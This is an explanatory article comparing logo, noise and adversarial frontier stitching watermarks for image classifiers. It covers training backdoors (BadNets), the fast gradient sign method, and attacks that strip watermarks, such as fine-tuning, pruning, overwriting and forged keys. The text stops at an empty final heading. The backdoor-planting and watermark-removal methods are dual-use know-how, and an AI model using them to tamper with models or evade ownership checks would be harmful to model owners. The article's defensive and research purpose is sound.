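# Logo, noise and adversarial frontier stitching watermarks for neural networks compared

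## How an image classifier is watermarked and checked through its answers

Watermarking a neural network means building into it a hidden mark of ownership that the owner can later check for. The idea comes from images, audio and video, where owners hide such marks in the files. In an image classifier, the mark can lie entirely in the model's behaviour. The owner trains the classifier to return predetermined answers to a small secret set of images, and later tests a suspect model by sending it those images and checking its answers. Three well-known watermarks of this kind differ mainly in the secret images. The logo watermark uses pictures with a fixed visible pattern added, the noise watermark uses pictures with random noise added, and adversarial frontier stitching uses pictures altered to lie close to the boundary where the classifier switches from one answer to another.

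### The classifier and its decision boundary

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and returns one number per class. The numbers serve as probabilities, and the class with the highest one becomes the label. The classifier computes them through a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, mostly weights, are set by training. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) describes experiments on three classifiers of digits, and even the smallest has 199,434 of these constants.

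Training starts from images with known labels. An algorithm measures the difference between the model's outputs and the labels as a single number, the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats these two steps many times. Since a model can do well on its training images and badly on others, engineers judge it by test accuracy, the share of images not used in training that it labels correctly.

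Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet. An image deep inside the region for "7" keeps its label under most small changes, while an image near the boundary can lose its label after an imperceptible change. Two classifiers with the same test accuracy will agree on most ordinary images, but their boundaries can differ considerably where ordinary images are rare, and watermarks use this freedom. A network has far more weights than its task requires, so many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, and the owner can choose one that also gives the secret answers.

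### A copied model behind an online service

Le Merrer and colleagues consider a leak in which somebody copies a company's model bit for bit and runs it behind an online service. The company suspects the theft but cannot inspect the machines, so it can only send images and receive labels, as any customer can. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, worry instead about a legitimate buyer who passes a model on or resells it in breach of the licence. In both cases the thief may first alter the copy, to suit a new task or to remove a watermark. Whatever model the thief ends up with is usually called the surrogate model, and the term also covers a new model the thief trains to imitate the original.

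An earlier kind of watermark does not help against a service of this sort because reading it requires the model's weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) wrote a string of bits into the weights of one layer by adding a term to the loss. Checking a watermark in the model's answers requires only queries, but such watermarks tend to be less robust, according to *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), because an operator can disturb the outputs and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the secret inputs.

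### Four steps

The secret inputs are called key images, and the answers a marked model should give to them are called key labels. Together they form the key, which many papers call a "trigger set".

1. The owner makes the key images, often about a hundred of them.
2. The owner assigns each one a key label. In the logo and noise watermarks this label is wrong on purpose; in frontier stitching it is the correct one.
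3. The owner trains the classifier until it returns the key labels, either from scratch with the key images mixed into the ordinary training data or by continuing the training of a finished model.
4. Later, the owner sends the key images to a suspect model and computes its watermark accuracy, the share of key images for which it returns the key label. If that share exceeds a decision threshold, the owner declares the model marked.

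Adi and colleagues watermarked an image classifier without visibly reducing its test accuracy. Their key consisted of 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the classifier's task, each with a randomly chosen label (one was labelled "automobile"). They added two key images to every batch of ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model without the watermark had a test accuracy of 93.42% and a watermark accuracy of 7.0%. A model trained from scratch with the key reached 93.81% and 100%, and a model given the key only after ordinary training reached 93.65% and 100%.

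The 7.0% matters as much as the 100%, because an unmarked model, meaning one trained independently and without access to the marked model, also matches some key labels by chance. With ten classes and random key labels, this should happen for about one image in ten. If the matches are independent, an unmarked model reaches 20 or more out of 100 only about once in 500 cases, so a threshold of 20% would be fairly safe for such a key. In frontier stitching, the key labels are correct and the images sit near a boundary, so Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gets each one right with probability one half. A threshold of 20% would then flag practically every unmarked model. Each kind of key therefore needs its own threshold, which researchers either derive from an assumption like this or measure by testing keys on independently trained models.

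### Backdoors

Step 3 works for wrong labels because somebody can train a backdoor into a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs set off. Security researchers first described backdoors as a threat. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and gets back one that passes every accuracy test but misbehaves on inputs the firm has chosen.

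In their simplest experiment, they took some training images of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, changed the label to a digit of their choice, and retrained the network on the altered and original images. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error rate on clean test images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On test images with the bright pixel, the network failed to return the planted label at most 0.09% of the time. In a separate experiment, a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign led the backdoored network to label it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

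Ordinary test images never contain the pattern, so a customer cannot detect a backdoor from test accuracy, and an owner can hide a watermark in the same way. The network in the digit experiment learned the pattern itself, since it also gave the planted label when the pattern appeared on images it had not been trained on. This can hurt an owner, because Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *SEW* that similar patterns often trigger the same answer. An attacker can therefore reconstruct a rough substitute and train the model to ignore it, which stops the real key from working too. Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures are less exposed to a partial leak of the key, because each picture has its own random label and leaking some of them reveals nothing about the others.

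Adi and colleagues also defined a backdoor as a set of inputs with a labelling that is wrong for every one of them. Logo and noise watermarks fit this definition, but frontier stitching does not, because its key inputs are labelled correctly. It relies on a different weakness of classifiers.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model mislabel it, even if nobody has tampered with the model's training. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in models nobody has tampered with, and contrast them with backdoors, which an attacker adds.

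The best-known way to produce them is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x* = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image and x* the altered one. J is the loss for the image and its true label, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, this step keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. Some papers print a minus sign because they use the formula to lower the loss for a particular wrong label instead.

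Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change matters because networks behave in a largely linear way and images have many pixels. In a purely linear model of a 28×28 image, which has 784 pixels, suppose every weight has size 0.1 and ε is also 0.1. Each pixel then changes the output by 0.01, and because these contributions all have the same sign, they add up to 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total is only about 0.28. This is also why random noise and an adversarial change affect a network very differently, even when the resulting pictures look alike to a person.

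On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε succeeds more often but makes the change more visible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method takes one quick step and does not look for the smallest change that would work. With a modest ε, some images cross the decision boundary and others stop short of it, and frontier stitching uses both kinds.

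Two further findings about adversarial examples matter for any watermark made from them. First, they often transfer, meaning that an image computed against one model also fools others with a different design or different training data. Second, training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, known as adversarial training, makes it more resistant to them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, this cut the stronger network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A developer who has never seen an owner's key, but uses adversarial training to make a model more resistant, may therefore produce one that classifies many frontier stitching images correctly.

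### What a good mark has to do

Lists of requirements vary from paper to paper, but five items bear on the comparison of the three marks.

Fidelity means that the watermark does little damage to the model's performance on its ordinary task. Most studies compare test accuracy with and without the watermark. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) requires the marked and unmarked models to give the same label to nearly all test images. This condition is stricter because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

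Robustness means that surrogate models keep the mark. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK* that robustness alone is worthless as a standard. A checker that ignores the suspect model's answers and always reports "marked" is perfectly robust, because no attack can defeat it, but it also reports every honest developer's model as marked. Setting the decision threshold below zero has the same effect. The standard must therefore also include what Lukas and colleagues call integrity, which means that unmarked models do not pass the check. An unmarked model that does pass is a false positive. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but lost marks more common. A report that 60% of the key answers survived an attack is hard to interpret without knowing what an unmarked model would score on the same key.

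Le Merrer and colleagues faced the same conflict when they defined an ideal watermark. It required every slightly altered copy of the marked model to agree with the original on all the key images, and every other model to disagree on at least one. No watermark can meet both requirements, because a slightly altered copy is itself another model. They instead counted mismatches and tolerated a limited number.

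Both the existence of the mark and the key must stay secret. Anyone who learns the key can retrain the model on the key images with other labels, so an owner who reveals it in a dispute probably cannot rely on it again, unless a trusted third party such as a court does the checking. Finally, the check should need few queries, because each key image requires one request to the suspect service. A very large key can also reduce the model's accuracy, while a very small one makes the result depend too much on chance.

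### How attackers respond

An attack on a watermark counts as a success only if the surrogate model stays useful. Adi and colleagues point out that setting all the weights to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the model. Researchers usually assume an adaptive attacker, who knows which watermarking method the owner used but does not have the key.

Some attackers leave the weights alone and alter incoming images before they reach the model, for instance by blurring or compressing them, or by passing them through a second network that redraws them. This query modification is meant to remove a logo or noise pattern while keeping the subject of the picture recognizable.

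Fine-tuning continues training on the attacker's own data, which changes the weights, so the model may stop giving the expected answers to the key images. Pruning sets weights that contribute little to zero, which may remove the watermark if it depends on parts of the network that ordinary images hardly use. Honest users also fine-tune models to adapt them to new tasks and prune them to fit on small devices, so a watermark that cannot survive these changes is of little use even when nobody is attacking it.

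In model extraction, the attacker sends a large number of images to the watermarked model and trains a new model on its answers. The attacker doesn't copy any weights, so the watermark reaches the new model only if the answers carry it. The attacker needs no more access than a customer has, but does need many suitable images and enough computing power for a full training run. Qiu and colleagues leave extraction out of their tests because, they argue, anyone with those resources would more likely build their own model. That choice is debatable, since *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) treats extraction as one of the two main deliberate attacks on a watermark.

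In the other attack, overwriting, the attacker adds a second watermark by the same method with a new key, hoping to make the first undetectable.

An attacker can forge an ownership claim without altering the watermark by picking some images, recording the model's answers, and presenting the result as a key, which the model then matches perfectly. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a time-stamped cryptographic commitment to the key before any dispute. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment reveals nothing about the key, and the owner cannot change its contents later. Their check also rejects any key with correct labels, because an accurate model would match ordinary, correctly labelled pictures whoever owned it. Frontier stitching would fail this check as it stands because its key includes correct labels.

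### The image collections

Four public datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is small and easy, and good classifiers classify more than 99% of its images correctly. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a replacement with the same number of images, format and split, but with ten kinds of fashion product instead of digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is much larger, with more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

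When key labels are random, a given watermark accuracy is stronger evidence if the dataset has more classes. An unmarked model matches a random key label about once in ten tries on the three smaller datasets and about once in a thousand on ImageNet, so a watermark accuracy of 10% is no better than chance on CIFAR-10 but would be strong evidence on ImageNet. Extra classes don't strengthen the evidence this way for frontier stitching, because it uses correct labels.

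## The logo watermark and the noise watermark

Both marks come from a team at IBM. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three ways of making key images and tested whether the resulting marks survive changes to the model. Later papers usually cite this work under Zhang's name. Four of the seven researchers also patented the method, and Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, go through the steps with an example. (Zhongshu Gu of IBM is not the Gu of *BadNets*.)

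### Making the key images

The owner first chooses a source class and a target class. In the patent's example these are "automobile" and "airplane", two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then take a photograph of an automobile from the training data, add a secret pattern to a copy of it, and label the copy "airplane". The owner repeats this with more automobile photographs to make the rest of the key. The originals stay in the training data under their correct label.

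For the logo watermark, the pattern in the example is the word "TEST". A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. A short formula describes the stamping:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the photograph, p is a picture of the logo, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the letters go and 0 everywhere else. The letters replace whatever was under them and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. Four letters in a very small font need a patch about 15 pixels wide and 5 high. The logo therefore changes at most 225 of the photograph's 3,072 numbers (about 7%), and a person still sees a car with a word written over it.

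The owner can vary the logo's wording, position, colour and font. Gu and his co-inventors want the range of possible marks to be so large that an attacker who knows the method still cannot guess the one in use. They also assume that it is difficult to reverse engineer a logo from the model.

For the noise watermark, the same automobile gets random numbers added to it:

x′ = x + z

Here z consists of 3,072 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which sets the strength of the noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, about two thirds of the values change by less than 0.1. The picture looks grainy, and the owner again labels it "airplane".

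The two patterns can change an image by a similar total amount. If the logo shifts each of its 225 numbers by 0.4, the distance between the original and the altered image is 0.4 × √225 = 6. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. But the logo concentrates its change in one small patch, while the noise spreads it over the whole picture, and this affects what a network can learn from each.

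The team's third type of key image comes from a different task altogether, such as a handwritten "1" that the model should label "airplane".

### Training on the mixture

The owner trains the classifier on the ordinary images and the key images together, so that the total loss has two parts:

L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′), t)

The first sum runs over the ordinary training images and the second over the key images. f(x) is the model's output for an image, y is the image's correct label, t is the target label, and ℓ is the loss for a single image.

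During training, the network receives the same automobile in two versions, a clean one labelled "automobile" and a stamped or noisy one labelled "airplane". Only the pattern differs between them, so the network must respond to it to match both labels. The many other clean automobiles in the training data keep the network from shifting its predictions for all automobiles towards "airplane". The procedure is the same as the backdoor attack in *BadNets*, except that the owner uses it to watermark the network.

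A key of 100 images would make up only 0.2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a network that didn't learn the key would still have a low average loss. Large networks still learn it because they have enough spare capacity to fit nearly all of their training data, including unusual examples.

### What the network learns from a logo

Most image classifiers apply small filters at every position of an image. Filters in the early layers respond to simple features, such as edges at a certain angle, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. The letters of a logo look the same in every key image, so training can produce filters that respond strongly to the letters, and can link that response to the label "airplane". When the logo is stamped on an image of a car, the response to the letters then outweighs the response to the wheels and windows.

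Since this rule depends on the letters rather than on particular photographs, it should also work on cars that were never in the key. The bright pixel in *BadNets* carried over to new images in the same way. An owner who needs fresh key images for a second check can therefore stamp the logo on new photographs without retraining the network. The owner couldn't do this with Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, because each has its own random label that the network has to memorise.

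How far the rule extends beyond cars is less clear. Gu and colleagues write in the patent that a marked model will return the target label for any image that contains the pattern. But if every key image shows a car, the training data fits a narrower rule equally well, in which only cars with "TEST" are labeled airplane. The model therefore might or might not label a stamped horse as an airplane. An owner who wants the broader rule can use several source classes, which the patent allows, or at least test the logo on other classes before relying on it.

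### What the network learns from noise

The inventors describe two possible outcomes for the noise watermark. The network may memorise the specific noise in the key, so that only the owner's key images trigger the planted answer. Or it may generalise, so that any noise from the same Gaussian distribution triggers it.

The outcome probably depends in part on how the owner draws the noise. Suppose the owner adds one pattern z to every key image. A network could detect z by multiplying each pixel value by the matching value of z and adding up the results. With σ = 0.1, a clean photograph typically gives a total within a few units of zero, because the positive and negative products mostly cancel. Adding z to the photograph raises the total by about 3,072 × 0.1², or 31, because each value of z is multiplied by itself. Somebody else's noise of the same strength changes the total by only about half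 a unit. One fixed pattern therefore works much like a faint logo covering the whole picture, and a network that learns it can distinguish the owner's noise from somebody else's.

If the owner draws new noise for every image, no fixed sum of this kind will work. The key images then share only their graininess, meaning that neighbouring pixels differ more than they do in clean photographs. A filter that compares neighbouring pixels responds to this everywhere in the image, and a later layer can average the responses. A network that learns this rule will treat anybody's noise as the mark. The network could instead memorise each noisy image, in which case even new noise from the owner would not work as the mark.

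A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it probably learns graininess more easily than a pattern with a different value at each of 3,072 positions. An owner can check which one the trained model learned by testing it on new photographs, first with the original noise and then with fresh noise.

### Checking a suspect service

One of the patent's claims adds a control to the usual check, in which the owner also sends an image without the pattern and expects its true label. The control would expose a broken model that matches the whole key only because it labels almost everything "airplane". Sending the clean version of each key image also shows whether the suspect model would have mistaken that car for an airplane even without the pattern.

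Gu and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that a single query is enough to detect a copy. If an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier has a test accuracy of 80% and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it labels about 2.2% of cars "airplane" without any pattern on them. A one-query check would therefore wrongly flag roughly one honest developer in 45. A handful of queries with clean controls would be much more reliable.

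The inventors also argue that an unmarked model will classify key images at random. This is unlikely for a small logo, because the car is still plainly visible and an unmarked model should usually still answer "automobile". Its watermark accuracy should therefore be well below the 10% expected from random answers, which favours the owner.

Noise is riskier because strong noise can hide the car. An unmarked model may then give the same wrong answer to nearly every noisy picture, and if that answer is the target label, the model's watermark accuracy will approach 100%. The binomial calculation that makes a 20% threshold look safe for Adi and colleagues' key assumes that matches are independent. The noise images share a source class, a kind of pattern and a label, so a hundred matches may be little more evidence than one. Random labels avoid the problem, since a model that gives one answer to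 everything matches only about a tenth of them. The owner of a noise watermark should test the key on several independently trained models before choosing a threshold, as a later comparison of eleven watermarks did.

### Accidental triggers, visibility and forged claims

A watermark pattern that works on new images can also be triggered by accident on a customer's images. Few photographs of cars contain the word "TEST", though pictures of prototype vehicles might, and an owner can lower the risk by choosing an arbitrary symbol. Grain is far more common in photographs. If a network has learned to treat any noise as the watermark, it may label cars photographed at night as airplanes. Measuring accuracy on a standard dataset will not reveal this problem, because the test images are mostly clean.

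The logo is easier to notice during a check. An operator who looks through incoming queries would see the same word on one car after another, and could block those images or answer them differently. Noisy images look more like the output of a cheap camera. They have a weakness of their own, though, because many services compress or resize images as a matter of routine, and both steps can smooth away some of the grain. (A 2021 experiment, covered below, tested both marks against deliberate cleaning.)

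A logo watermark is vulnerable if even one key image leaks. Anyone with the image can copy the logo onto other photographs and find the target label by querying the model. A thief who has the weights can then train the model to remove the watermark. One leaked noisy image reveals less, because the noise is hard to separate from the photograph without the original. Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage of noise, arguing that even an attacker who recovered the pattern would have trouble telling it from meaningless noise.

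But generalisation also makes noise weaker evidence of ownership. If the network has generalised, a rival can add new Gaussian noise to images of cars and present the result as their own key. A time-stamped commitment like that of Adi and colleagues would show which party registered a key first, but it would not stop a speculator from registering "noisy automobiles are airplanes" in advance without having seen the model. With nine possible wrong labels for a given source class, such a guess would be right about one time in nine. A logo with an unusual shape, colour and position is much harder to guess, provided the network has learned that logo closely enough to ignore others.

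### IBM's own tests

Molloy and colleagues tested their marks on two datasets, which the data-science site Analytics Vidhya identified as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that their method verified ownership of all the remotely deployed models with 100% accuracy, without affecting the models' accuracy on normal images. They also describe the marks as robust against fine-tuning, pruning and model inversion.

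Watermarking seems to have reduced accuracy very little. In TNW's *IBM came up with a watermark for neural networks* (2018), Marc Stoecklin, one of the researchers, gave CIFAR-10 accuracies of 78.6% for a model without a watermark and 78.41% for one with it, but didn't specify the type of watermark. The difference of 0.19 percentage points amounts to 19 of 10,000 test images. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the result is compatible with no loss. Stoecklin also reported a negligible increase in training time and no slowdown in classification.

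However, the network was fairly weak for CIFAR-10 and far less accurate than Adi and colleagues' classifier. IBM's result therefore does not show whether a stronger classifier would also keep its accuracy, or whether the watermark would be as durable in it.

The 100% figure shows that the owner recognised the team's own marked models, but the IBM paper sets no decision threshold, so the figure doesn't show how often the check would accuse an honest developer.

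In a model inversion attack, an attacker who has the model chooses a label and adjusts the pixels of an image until the model assigns it that label with high confidence. Against the logo watermark, the attacker would hope that an image built for "airplane" reveals the letters of the logo.

It makes sense that inversion fails to reveal the logo, because the network has seen thousands of real airplanes and only a few stamped cars under the same label, so wings and sky can dominate the reconstruction. A noise pattern would be even harder to recognise, because a poor reconstruction also looks like noise. But an attacker can instead search for a small change that makes the network classify cars as airplanes. The reconstruction of substitute patterns by Qiu and colleagues, mentioned above, shows that an attacker does not need to recover the exact logo. Resistance to inversion therefore does not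 guarantee that the key stays secret.

The team's list of attacks does not include query modification, model extraction, overwriting or an attacker who presents a forged key. In VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*, Stoecklin presented the method as the first robust way to prove that someone had stolen a model, but the tests support claims only about three attacks on two small-image datasets. Le Merrer and colleagues had also already proposed checking a watermark through remote queries in 2017.

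Within about a year, *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking* (2019) presented two attacks that remove watermarks based on logos, noise or secret sets of inputs while keeping the model useful. One attack needs only the model's answers, the other needs its weights, and neither needs the original labelled training data or the key. The same researchers found that an attacker can also detect whether a model carries such a watermark. Later fine-tuning tests produced further failures, so the original fine-tuning result does not hold for every way of continuing the training.

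### The 2018 re-test

*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) was the first outside comparison, and appeared in the same year as the IBM paper. The researchers rebuilt several watermarks from their published descriptions and tested them on four combinations of dataset and network. They included the three IBM marks, frontier stitching, the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, and DeepSigns. DeepSigns, which three of the five researchers had developed, performed best overall.

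In the version of DeepSigns that an owner checks by querying the model, the key consists of random images with random labels. The owner begins with a larger set, marks the model, and keeps only the images that the marked model gets right and the unmarked one gets wrong, so the marked model is guaranteed a perfect score and that particular unmarked model a score of zero. An owner could filter logo or noise images in the same way, so part of DeepSigns' advantage may come from the selection rather than the images.

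Each key in the comparison had 20 images. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after marking. The "small" CIFAR-10 network is a plain convolutional network, and the "wide" one is larger and more accurate.

| Watermark | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, wide network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three IBM marks, averaged | 98.54 → 98.51 | 78.47 → 77.53 | 91.42 → 91.65 | 74.73 → 74.09 |
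| Frontier stitching | 98.54 → 98.24 | 80.60 → 77.03 | 91.42 → 77.0 | 74.73 → 74.73 |
| Abstract pictures | 98.54 → 97.48 | 80.60 → 80.18 | 91.42 → 91.36 | 74.73 → 74.73 |
| DeepSigns | 98.54 → 98.61 | 78.47 → 81.48 | 91.42 → 92.03 | 74.73 → 73.83 |

The IBM marks lower accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, which agrees with Stoecklin's figures and extends them to stronger networks and to ImageNet. Because the table averages the three marks, one of them could still cause a larger loss. On the small CIFAR-10 network, for instance, the average loss of 0.94 points could come from one mark causing a loss of 2.8 points and the other two causing none.

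Frontier stitching lowered the wide network's accuracy by more than 14 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the training procedure. They embedded it by training on the 20 key images alone, whereas the other methods mixed key images with ordinary training data. A network trained only on 20 unusual pictures can easily get worse at its normal task, whatever the pictures look like. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether adversarial key images damage a model more than logos or noise do. The small CIFAR-10 networks also had different baseline accuracies, 80.60% in two rows and 78.47% in the other two.

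#### Thresholds and false positives

The IBM team had not set a decision threshold for its watermarks, so Chen and colleagues chose 80%. With 20 key images, a model that gets five wrong scores 75% and no longer counts as marked.

Chen and colleagues' 80% threshold is strict. If an unmarked model matched each key label independently with a probability of one in ten, it would match eight or more of 20 labels only about once in 2,400 cases. A 40% threshold would then be quite safe, and a surrogate model that still matched 60% of the key would be strong evidence of copying, yet under the 80% threshold it would be classed as unmarked. The independence assumption is doubtful for logo and noise keys, which is a reason for caution, but an 80% threshold will still count some damaged watermarks as lost when their owners could have recognised them.

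The same threshold makes false positives unlikely. Chen and colleagues tried the keys on six unmarked models, some with the same design as the marked model and some with a different one. The IBM marks produced no false positives, but frontier stitching did, which the researchers attribute to the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models. Six models is a small sample, though. A check that wrongly flags 39% of all unmarked models would still clear six in a row about 5% of the time.

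#### Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

All three IBM marks survived when the attacker fine-tuned the model on the owner's original training data with the ordinary loss, in every training setting that Chen and colleagues used. This supports the IBM team's claim, at least for those settings.

Their pruning results are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. In the text, the researchers write that the IBM marks had consistently high detection rates on the medium and large datasets over a wide range of pruning, and that noise was the most robust of the three. But according to the captions of their graphs, the detection rate was zero for the logo watermark on CIFAR-10 and for all three IBM marks on ImageNet.

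The captions are probably more accurate. They refer to particular curves, and one notes that several lines overlap at zero. They also fit the researchers' summary of the IBM marks, which lists inconsistent performance across benchmarks as their drawback. If the captions are right, noise survived pruning on CIFAR-10 but the logo did not, and neither survived it on ImageNet. That would seriously weaken IBM's general claim of robustness to pruning, which was based on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

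One possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that a logo depends on a few filters for its letters, while a texture affects filters across the whole image, so removing some weights harms the texture watermark less. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why noise failed on ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues may also have tested a different noise watermark from the one IBM designed. They describe the third IBM method as using "random images", whereas the patented method adds noise to photographs of a known class. A picture of pure noise contains no car that the network would otherwise recognise, so its assigned label may be easier to learn and retain. If they used such pictures, the apparent advantage of noise over logos may not apply to IBM's method.

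In the overwriting test, Chen and colleagues called a watermark robust only if it survived on every benchmark. DeepSigns and IBM's unrelated images met this standard. The logo and noise watermarks each failed on at least one benchmark, but the rating does not distinguish one failure from four. IBM's list of attacks did not include overwriting, and this result suggests that the omission mattered.

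### A separate class for the key images

Both IBM watermarks use an existing class as the key label, so the model has to learn, for example, to classify a car with a logo as an airplane. *Protecting IP of deep neural networks with watermarking* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a new class for the key images instead. For the automobile with "TEST" on it, a ten-class model would get an eleventh output and be trained to assign stamped images to that class and all other images to the original ten.

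Zhong and colleagues argue that giving the key images a new class avoids twisting the original decision boundary and helps the network learn the features of those images. With IBM's labels, the "airplane" region has to extend to pictures that look almost exactly like cars, whereas with a new class the boundary between cars and airplanes can stay where it was. The new region still takes space from existing classes, in this case mostly from "automobile", so if the pattern is faint, some ordinary cars could fall into the new class.

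They tested the idea on three datasets, varying the strength of the pattern and the number of key images. They report better classification accuracy and more efficient verification than existing schemes when the pattern was weak or the key was small. A wrong label should be hardest to teach under those conditions, because a weak pattern leaves the altered car image very close to the original, and a small key gives the network few examples from which to learn the difference.

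A new class also makes a check more conclusive. An unmarked ten-class model cannot return an eleventh class, so a single such answer from a suspect service would be much stronger evidence than a car mislabelled as an airplane. But a thief who has the weights can see that a classifier for ten kinds of object has eleven outputs. The thief can then ignore the last output and return the most likely of the other ten, which for a stamped car may well be "automobile".

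## Adversarial frontier stitching

For logo and noise watermarks, the owner trains a classifier to make mistakes that would be unlikely in an independent model. Le Merrer and colleagues, who posted their method in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2020, instead train the classifier to correctly label images that should be hard for other classifiers. The owner perturbs ordinary images so that they lie near the decision boundary, then adjusts the boundary until the classifier labels them all correctly. A suspect model that labels nearly all of these images correctly is probably a copy, provided that an independent model would get many of them wrong. Most criticism of the method concerns that condition.

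### Why the key lies near the boundary

Le Merrer and colleagues reject two simpler keys, including one made of ordinary images with their correct labels. Every accurate classifier would match that key.

The owner could also pick ordinary images and fine-tune the model to give different answers to them. These images may lie far from the boundary, so fine-tuning has to move a large part of it, which also changes the labels of many other ordinary images. This argument holds if the owner fine-tunes on the key images alone, but it is less convincing for the IBM marks and the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues. Those key images also carry wrong labels, but they reduce accuracy very little because their owners mix them with ordinary training data.

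An image close to the decision boundary avoids both problems. Two equally accurate models can label it differently, and a small local shift in the boundary is enough to change its label.

### Making and embedding the key

The owner starts with a finished classifier, a set of labelled images, a key size and a perturbation strength ε. The first of the paper's two algorithms then runs as follows.

1. Perturb the labelled images with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the model's loss.
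2. Pick a perturbed image at random, and discard it if the model had already mislabelled the original.
3. If the model mislabels the perturbed image, add it to the key as a true adversary. If the model still labels it correctly, add it as a false adversary. In both cases the key label is the correct label of the original image.
4. Continue until the key holds equal numbers of both, for instance 50 and 50, ignoring further images of a kind that is already complete.
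5. Fine-tune the model on the key until it labels every key image correctly.

Suppose the original model correctly classifies two handwritten sevens. After the perturbation, it classifies the first as a "1" and the second still as a "7". The first image is a true adversary and the second a false adversary, but both enter the key with the label "7". The names describe the original model's behaviour; the marked model classifies both kinds correctly.

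The value of ε has to suit the model. If it is very small, the model will still classify nearly every perturbed image correctly, and the owner will find too few true adversaries. If it is very large, the owner will find too few false ones.

Le Merrer and colleagues include false adversaries, which the original model already classifies correctly, to limit how far the boundary moves during fine-tuning. To learn that a perturbed 7 is not a "1", a network could enlarge its whole region for "7" at the expense of "1". That would correct the key image but also mislabel some ordinary ones. If the key also contains a perturbed 1 that lies near the same stretch of boundary and that the model still classifies as "1", enlarging the region too far raises the loss. The smallest change that fits both images is then a narrow bulge around the true adversary. The name "stitching" refers to the way the boundary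 winds between the key images like a thread.

How well this works probably depends on how the owner fine-tunes the model. The published algorithm trains only on the key images, so 50 false adversaries have to hold the entire boundary in place. Chen and colleagues blamed that procedure for the loss of more than 14 points of accuracy in their re-test. In *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, Namba and Sakuma (2019) instead describe the embedding as retraining on the key images together with the ordinary training images. The ordinary images would hold the boundary in place almost everywhere, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

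### The reverse of a backdoor

In frontier stitching, the marked model correctly classifies the true adversaries, which the original model gets wrong. The owner therefore recognises a copy by its unusually accurate answers on these inputs, whereas a logo watermark identifies a copy by a planted error.

Frontier stitching adds no hidden trigger that could cause a mistake on a customer's image, and nobody who learns the key can use it to make the model misbehave. Legitimate maintenance is also less likely to weaken the mark. Improving a backdoored model's handling of odd images may erase the planted errors, but the same improvement pushes a stitched model towards the key labels.

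The drawback is that correct answers are weaker evidence of copying. An independent developer will hardly ever train a model to call one particular stamped car an airplane, but every developer wants a model that recognises a slightly altered 7, and some will succeed without having seen the owner's model. A stitched key can identify a copy only if such success is rare, so the owner needs an estimate of how rare it is.

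### Counting a suspect's errors

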